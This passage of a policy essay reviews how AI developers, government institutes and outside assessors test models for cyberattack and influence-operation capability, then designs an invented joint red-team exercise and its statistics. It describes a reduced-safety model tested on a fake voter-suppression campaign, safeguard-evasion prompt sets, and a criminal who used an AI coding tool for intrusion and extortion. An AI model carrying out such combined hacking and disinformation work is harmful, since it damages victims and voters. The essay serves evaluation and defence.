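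Anthropic ran the influence test on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, describes how the model had to run a whole campaign on a simulated social media platform while moderators and opposing users got in its way. In one scenario, it had to create a fake grassroots movement to discourage people from voting. Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training because it wanted to know what the model could do, and a normal version might have refused.

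Refusal tests measure a model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. Anthropic tested its Opus 5 model on a new set of long conversations about elections and counted fewer failed and borderline responses than with Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but it gives little indication of how much damage the model could do if somebody got past them. Both refusal and capability tests are necessary because the danger comes from a capable model with weak safeguards.

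The simulated platform has no real voters, so it can show that a model can manage accounts, adapt to a moderator and keep a story going, but not that anyone would believe the story. Google DeepMind has instead tested persuasion on real people, without simulating a campaign. It added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, alongside cyberattack, in September 2025. For Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, it compared how people's beliefs changed after they interacted with the model and after they read material not produced by AI. The model was more persuasive but stayed below Google's alert level. Google has since moved on to its Gemini 4 models, so the result is more useful as a guide to the method than to what its current systems can do.

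| Developer | Cyberattack | Influence or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Tracked category; both models rated Critical | Not a tracked category; usage rules and account investigations |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Own section of the card; results affect access | Campaign test under agentic safety |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Formal capability level | Formal capability level; study of changes in people's beliefs |

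The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", which would include most CMX participants.

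OpenAI signed the code but does not include persuasion in its tracked categories, which seems inconsistent. The explanation may be that developers must send full assessments to the EU's AI Office under the code but do not always have to publish them. OpenAI could be testing for manipulation without reporting the results in a system card. The code also does not require anyone to test its four risks in combination.

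No published capability assessment appears to have tested cyberattack and influence in one connected scenario, and separate tests could miss how AI helps link the two. Suppose a campaign has three steps, all of which must work: hackers steal files, somebody picks a damaging one and builds a false story around it, and fake accounts spread the story. In this invented example, the chances of success without AI are 20%, 50% and 30%, so the whole campaign succeeds 3% of the time. An AI system raises the first chance to 40% and the last to 60%. Separate cyberattack and influence testing teams would measure both changes correctly and could calculate that the campaign now succeeds 12% of the time. But if the system is also good at finding a usable scandal in the stolen files, and raises the middle chance to 90%, the true figure is about 22%, and neither team would have tested that step. The system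 might equally be no help with the middle step, in which case the separate tests would miss nothing.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, and outside testers contribute to the cards mainly on other questions. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, lists evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI behaviour. Both tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and the institute also tested how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

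### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have more experience testing models jointly. Nine countries and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercises have focused more on methods than on ranking models.

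The first joint test was a small pilot in 2024. American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They did this partly to learn how small differences in method affect a result. If one institute lets a model answer once and another lets it try five times, the second may report a much more capable model.

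Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The listed participants were all the founding members except the United States. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI system and human reviewers both marked the answers.

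The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than in others. The AI marker was sometimes unreliable, so human reviewers had to check it. Translation also caused problems, because a prompt that is plainly criminal in English may sound harmless or absurd when translated word for word. The participants recommended clearer instructions for the human markers and translations that fit the local culture. Anyone testing for influence would need both, since a false story aimed at Kenyan voters has to work in Kiswahili and mention things that Kenyans care about.

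In the third exercise, reported in July 2025, the same nine members tested AI agents, models that take actions with software tools. The tasks came from public test sets. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cyberattack. Participants focused on how to run such tests, since settings such as the number of attempts can change the outcome, and a final score may not show what an agent did along the way.

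This is the closest the network has come to joining the two fields. Fraud depends on deceiving people, and a real fraudster might well start with data that an intruder has stolen. But the strands had different leaders and tasks, and no stolen data passed between them. The arrangement was like a NATO exercise and an EU exercise held in the same month with no shared events. The work did show that nine governments can agree on tasks, languages and marking rules, which is most of the administrative work a joint scenario would need.

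### What outside assessors may see and publish

Outside specialists need access to a developer's models and permission to publish their findings. Access and permission have both improved since the summer of 2026. In June of that year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of the test before publication.

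Anthropic announced looser terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and then share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

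A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published assessment, as an early example shows. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

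That is much better than silence, because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning. EU officials can face the same problem when NATO withholds classified evidence. A study of cyberattack would probably withhold even more, since its evidence can include a working method of attack.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms differ.

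| Assessor and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; company can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; approved contacts | Two reports; company can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and tests | Own editorial control; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

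Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

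Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the smallest and most precisely described arrangement. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish the access it requested and received. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report and can hear complaints. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because a public warning is most useful before a model is on sale.

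OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce called its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's complaint seems fair given Altman's promise, but the new terms are still an improvement on those in June, when OpenAI had to approve METR's whole account.

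The subject matter of current assessments is a bigger obstacle to a combined test of influence and cyberattack than the redactions are. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether models misbehave during training and internal use and whether its safeguards would catch them, but not what a hostile person could do with a model. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, and has talked to the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody on either list is there as a specialist in influence operations.

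### Real campaigns and tabletop exercises

Attackers have already used one AI system for both intrusion and persuasion, though against a small group of victims rather than the public. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The model helped the criminal break in, go through the stolen data and decide how much money to demand, and it wrote threatening messages tailored to each victim. Because the threats were based on the stolen data, this is a clear case of a handoff from intrusion to persuasion in which one system helped with both stages.

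There is less evidence of a public influence campaign. In June 2025, OpenAI described accounts that it connected to Chinese hacking groups. Some had asked for help breaking into computers, and some for help with code to run many phones that would post and like things on social media. This shows that people interested in one activity may be interested in the other, but not that they stole something and then built a story on it. There seems to be no public account of an AI system carrying out both the theft and the influence work in a single campaign.

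Tabletop exercises on AI incidents have mostly involved cyber specialists. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two in 2024, the first with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry and the second with about 150 participants. Participants practised sharing information about attacks that involve AI systems, and disinformation was not the main subject. CISA used the lessons in a guide to cooperation between companies and government.

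The best match is an exercise that NATO and Ukraine's joint training centre held in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in 2026. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, describes the exercise. Over three days, Ukrainian specialists played attackers from the fictional country of Karti, who caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in neighbouring Perantsa. They also ran AI-generated social media campaigns claiming that Karti was helping people whom Perantsa could not. NATO teams successfully defended the infrastructure in two of three scenarios.

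The weaknesses were familiar. Yvonne Rotter, a German officer who directs a military centre for digitalisation, said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other" and do not always coordinate what they tell the public. Some players took part from their home countries and struggled to coordinate across time zones. Rotter also thought the Ukrainian teams were more creative, faster and better at using AI.

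FDD concluded in June 2026 that NATO should hold more exercises in which attackers disrupt infrastructure and use AI to compromise public communication at the same time. The proposal is sensible because cyber and press officers rarely practise together. But it is meant to improve the skills of NATO's defenders, and an exercise designed for that cannot also measure how dangerous a model is. The Ukrainian attackers had AI, wartime experience and quicker teamwork, so nobody can tell how much of their success came from the AI. To find out, the organisers would have needed a second group of equally skilled attackers working without the AI system against the same defences.

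## Designing a joint AI assessment exercise from these methods

CMX and PACE test responders, while an AI assessment measures how much a system helps an attacker or what it can do by itself, so organisers who borrow from these exercises must adjust nearly every rule. In PACE17, the Council of the EU cared more about the crisis machinery than about how the fictional crisis ended. The outcome matters most in an AI assessment, because organisers need to know how often the simulated attack succeeds with and without the AI system.

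A hint can rescue a week-long rehearsal for officials, but in an AI assessment it could turn a failed attack into a successful one, and nobody could then tell what the AI system had contributed. Surprise matters less for the specialists playing attackers than it does for responders. Real attackers choose their dates and prepare, so these specialists can prepare too, provided that those with and without the AI system get the same amount of time.

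There seems to be no public example of anyone applying PACE's methods to an AI assessment. The proposals for doing so are therefore inferences from how the exercises worked, unless a named source makes them.

### Testing the model or testing the institutions

A model test measures how much an AI system helps an attacker, while an institution test examines how officials or companies cope after someone has misused such a system.

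Institution tests are closer to CMX, and RAND, an American research organisation, has run several. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France at which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so the officials could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one developer. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks because they had no independent way to assess them.

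Repeating an institution test with new people can show which reactions depend on who takes part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four RAND runs, each with different participants, of a scenario in which players recommend an American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have also been privately rehearsing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. These rehearsals can't measure a model's abilities, because the planners decide in advance what the fictional attackers can do.

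Organisers need a comparison group for a model test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with one, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges, about half with AI tools and the rest without. The researchers found little statistically clear evidence that AI helped people complete a whole attack. The models they tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so the method is now more useful than the result.

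Two NATO exercises in the autumn of 2026 used AI as a training tool, so their results describe the teams rather than the AI. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that Crossed Swords brought AI agents into training for offensive cyber operations. In SYNESIS, teams from 13 countries practised crisis communication on an AI simulation of a society, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026). A test of a model's ability to influence people needs a public that can react to a false story without any real person seeing it, and SYNESIS provides one.

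If the two designs were combined in one event and live defenders stopped an attack, organisers couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the defenders were good. It would be better to run the model test first and use its result as the starting point for the institution test. Officials like those in RAND's sessions would then have independent evidence about the model as well as the developer's claims.

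### What carries over from PACE17

In PACE, one organisation leads each round and the other uses events from it for its own aims. In a joint AI assessment, cyberattack specialists could lead by choosing the target and the calendar, while influence specialists tested whether the AI system helped them adapt a false story to a new audience. Each field would then learn something useful even if the combined attack failed. However, the lead team might write a scenario that leaves the other with little to do. Swapping the lead in a second round would help but double the cost. Organisers would also still have to define joint success, since each team would be pursuing a separate aim.

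PACE17 used a time jump that fixed the outcome of the ministers' meeting and gave it to the staff. This method suits testing even better than it suited the exercise, because every influence specialist can start from the same stolen files, and nobody does well merely because an earlier colleague got lucky. But if the specialist cannot ask for a better file, the test may miss the help that makes an AI system dangerous. Organisers should fix the earlier result in the separate tests and let it vary in the joint one.

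PACE17's directing staff were joint but not neutral, because they came from the same three institutions as many of the players. The people who run and score an AI assessment should be more independent. They should not work for the developer, which would prefer a reassuring result, or for a specialist team that wants its own field to look important. Software can do part of the scoring. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents a system for testing AI agents in simulated cyberattacks, in which a separate module checks the outcome and attributes failures. Such a module can confirm that a team obtained the right file, but a person still has to judge whether a fictional newspaper editor would believe the leak.

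Those judges should not know who had the AI system. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which discusses hiding this information from assessors as one partial remedy for bias caused by expectations. It will not always work, because an unusually polished report may reveal that its author had the system.

The log for an AI assessment should include messages, as PACE17's did, along with everything the specialists type into the system and everything it produces. Evaluators could then see whether the system suggested a connection between two files or a specialist had already mentioned it. PACE17 also required players to say when they had sent the same classified information over two systems. In an AI assessment, this rule would stop evaluators from counting one idea twice. Because the log would gather the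 most dangerous material in one place, it would need stronger protection than anything else in the exercise.

The request-for-information form used in PACE17 is hard to transfer to an AI assessment because it required a justification. A specialist might notice a connection only while writing the justification, so the test would measure the effect of the form as well as that of the AI system. It would be safer to use one-line requests during play and collect the reasons at the end of the day.

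The rules on what information each specialist may see have to be ready before play begins. An influence specialist does not need to know how a colleague entered a network, and a cyberattack specialist does not need the false story. But a rule that removes too much can hide the link the organisers are looking for. For example, if the directing staff delete the date from a stolen memo, the influence specialist can no longer see that the memo contradicts what its author said in public a week later. A pilot run with a few harmless files would reveal most such mistakes.

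Finally, AI assessors should collect their lessons separately before sharing them, as in PACE17, because otherwise people tend to adopt the most confident person's version. Each specialist has seen only half of the attack, so the directing staff must check both accounts against the log. Assessors still need a success rate, which the accounts can help explain.

### An invented exercise in a closed simulation

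Suppose a government institute wants to know whether an AI system helps attackers turn stolen files into a public campaign. It builds a practice network for the pension office of a fictional country and keeps it off the internet. Software simulates the country's 10,000 residents, and the directing staff can measure how much they trust the office. The directing staff hide a few embarrassing files among thousands of dull ones.

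The roles are:

- **Specialists:** 40 people who know cyberattack and 40 who know influence operations. The organisers draw lots to form 40 pairs, one person from each field, and draw again to give 20 pairs the AI system. The other 20 pairs have ordinary search and office tools.
- **Directing staff:** eight people who run the fictional office and its residents, carry material between the specialists and keep the log. Two of them only score results and do not know which pairs had the AI system.
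- **Developer:** supplies one fixed version of the model and a technical contact, but has no part in scoring.
- **Safety officer:** reads what the specialists produce and can suspend play at any time.

Whole pairs receive the AI system because partners exchange material. If only the cyberattack specialist had it, the influence specialist would benefit too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. Randomising by pair means that 80 people produce only 40 results. Even with 80 people, the exercise would be smaller than many uplift studies, since the median among those Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 participants.

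Fixing the version matters because developers change models without telling users. One of the experts interviewed had noticed the same model refusing many more requests than when planning began. Refusals can affect results a great deal. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. The institute must therefore choose between the model as customers get it and a version with weaker safeguards, and use the same one in every run.

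Each pair plays for one day and finishes its reports the next morning.

| Phase | Who works | What crosses the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Directing staff | The same briefing and definition of success for every pair |
| 09:00–13:00, network stage | Cyberattack specialist | Up to five files and a half-page note on what they contain, with nothing about how the specialist got them |
| 13:00–14:00, release check | Directing staff and safety officer | The same package, minus anything that breaks the release rules |
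| 14:00–18:00, public stage | Influence specialist, who may ask the cyberattack specialist for two more files | Residents' trust scores, which go to the scorers; the campaign itself stays in the simulation |
| Next morning | Both specialists | Two separate written accounts, then a joint discussion |

Real campaigns can start within hours of an incident. According to Daily Baltic, Jānis Sārts, who directs NATO's strategic communications centre, said that a major effort to blame Ukraine began four hours after drones arrived in Poland.

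A run succeeds if the package contains at least one embarrassing file and trust in the pension office falls by a set amount before 18:00. If the cyberattack specialist finds nothing useful, the run fails, and the directing staff give the influence specialist a standard package so that they still get a result that afternoon for the separate test of the public stage.

The organisers also need stopping rules, covering the statistics as well as safety:

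- Anyone may suspend play if a connection to the outside world appears, if a specialist finds a flaw that also exists in a real product, or if a draft mentions a real person or community.
- Only the head of the exercise may restart play or end it.
- Every run ends at 18:00, even if trust is still falling.
- The institute completes all 40 runs unless safety prevents it. Stopping as soon as the results look impressive would exaggerate them.

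Suspended runs need a separate scoring rule. An AI system that does something alarming may be about to succeed, so discarding runs suspended for that reason could make the system look less capable than it is. The institute could report two success rates, one counting suspended runs as failures and the other counting them as successes.

### What 20 runs can show

The following numbers are also invented. In separate tests, pairs with the AI system complete the network stage in 50% of runs and the public stage, starting from the standard package, in 40%. If the stages are independent, meaning that success in one does not change the chance of success in the other, 20% of pairs (0.5 × 0.4), or four out of 20, should complete both. In the joint test, nine of the 20 pairs with the AI system succeed.

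Results from a small number of runs can be misleading, so the institute calculates a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with the results.

| Joint result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Chance of at least this many successes if the true rate were 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | About 1% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.77 | About 26% |

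The interval for nine successes is entirely above 0.20, which suggests that the stages interact. Two successes in five runs would be a similar rate but would not suggest an interaction, because chance alone would produce two or more successes over a quarter of the time. The trial guidelines set a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. On the same one-sided test, nine successes would narrowly miss that threshold and ten would meet it.

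Five runs is a realistic number for an expensive test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses five runs of a simulated attack on a company network, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). It also records progress through nine milestones, so even an unfinished attack provides information. Human studies can also be small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including one with eight people that found no evidence of uplift and one with 57 novices that found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. These two studies tested different things, but the one with eight people could have detected little except a very large effect.

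The calculation treats 0.20 as exact, although it is the product of two estimates. If each estimate came from only 20 runs, their product could plausibly lie between about 0.06 and 0.34. That range overlaps with the joint interval, which makes the case for an interaction much weaker. With 200 runs of each separate test, the range narrows to about 0.16 to 0.24. It therefore makes sense to run the separate tests many times before starting the joint one.

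The joint rate can also be high without any help from the handoff. Suppose the organisers had let people choose their own partners, and half of the pairs were strong in both fields. Strong pairs complete the two stages at rates of 0.8 and 0.7, and weak pairs at 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the joint rate is 0.29 because the same pairs tend to succeed at both stages. Drawing lots for partners removes most of this effect, but it doesn't remove a cause that affects both stages on the same day, such as a slow connection to the AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that assessors should separate harm that spreads between domains from harms that share a cause.

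The log can help evaluators find where the interaction occurred. Suppose ten of the 20 pairs completed the network stage, as the separate test predicted, and nine of those ten then completed the public stage, instead of the expected four. The improvement came after the handoff, so evaluators would look at what was in the handoff packages and how the influence specialists used it.

To measure uplift, the institute still needs the results from the 20 pairs without the AI system. If three of those pairs succeed, the success rate rises from 0.15 without the system to 0.45 with it, a gain of 30 percentage points, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 53 points. If eight succeed, the gain is only 5 points. In that case, stolen files would still make a campaign more effective, but the AI system would have contributed little.

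The result depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Ordinary search is a good choice for finding out what AI adds in general. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds to the models already available, in which case the comparison pairs should have an older or freely downloadable model. Curi reports that a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal data from customers of South Korean banks, and asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Attackers can evidently switch models between stages, which a test of one model would not capture.

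### Objections to a joint exercise

Experts may make the missing connection without help from an AI system. A cyberattack specialist who knows that a colleague needs embarrassing material will look for it anyway. The comparison pairs largely account for this, because their experts can make the same connection, which raises their success rate too. The comparison does not help if the experts are too skilled to benefit from an AI system that would help weaker attackers. In RAND's trial, the gain on the easiest attack was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, though the evidence for a difference was limited.

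A test of pairs also reveals little about individuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats uplift to groups and institutions as relevant to a separate threat model. If the institute is worried about one person acting alone, the same participant should play both stages, switching tasks at the point where a pair would hand over the work.

One pension office covers very few of the ways to combine theft and deception. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out the others, which is a strong reason not to use a negative result to reassure anyone. A positive result from a single scenario, however, is enough to show that the separate tests missed something. To choose further scenarios, organisers could borrow from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI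 Misuse* (2025), which narrows a large set of possible cyberattacks by actor, target and vector (the route the attack takes). For instance, they could keep the same attackers and replace the pension office with a hospital. Each new scenario would need another 40 runs, so two or three is a realistic limit.

The combined findings may be too sensitive to share. A report on how to pick useful files and a report on how to time a campaign might each be fairly harmless, but together they amount to a plan. The institute could publish the success rates, the number of runs, the comparison tools and the fact that the stages interacted, and keep the packages and the log sealed. A reader independent of both the institute and the developer could check that the sealed material supports the published conclusion, though the public would still have to trust that reader. Security limits are common in this field.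 Paskov and colleagues learned that three of 16 studies were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The institute would also have no complete reporting template to follow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests on chemical and biological risks, offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer. The exercise needs 80 specialists for a day each, directing staff, and a simulation that somebody has to build. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Their results support this advice, since almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and it is hard to measure a difference between groups on a test that everyone fails.

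But separate tests leave out the handoff, which may be the bottleneck. A relay test can check this without taking another day of any cyberattack specialist's time. The organisers give 20 influence specialists the standard package and give 20 others real packages from earlier network tests. All 40 use the AI system. If eight succeed in one group and 18 in the other, the contents of the package matter. The relay test doesn't measure uplift or the effect of asking for more files, so the live exercise is still useful when the relay test shows a large gap.

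A joint exercise is not worth running when the separate results already confine the joint success rate to a narrow range. Suppose the network stage succeeds half the time and the public stage 95% of the time. If the stages are independent, the joint rate would be 0.475. Even a perfect handoff could raise it only to 0.5, and 20 runs could not detect that difference. If almost nobody can complete the network stage, there will be hardly any packages to hand over, and the organisers should wait for a stronger model or choose an easier target.

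The exercise is also a waste if it cannot change a decision. A developer whose model has already reached the highest cyber risk level has to apply strong cyber safeguards whatever the joint result, so the test would be useful only if it could lead to something else, such as better monitoring for influence operations. Organisers should not run the exercise if they cannot keep the simulation closed, if the developer will not keep the model's version unchanged, or if nobody who can act on the findings is allowed to read them.

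An institute that can manage only five runs should not present a success rate as conclusive, but it could watch a few pairs closely and describe how they used the AI system. Statistical power matters less in a descriptive study, as the laboratory paper argues, although more participants would still make observers more likely to see something important. Such a study might show that people ignore the AI system when choosing files but depend on it to summarise them, which would help the organisers decide which task to test next.
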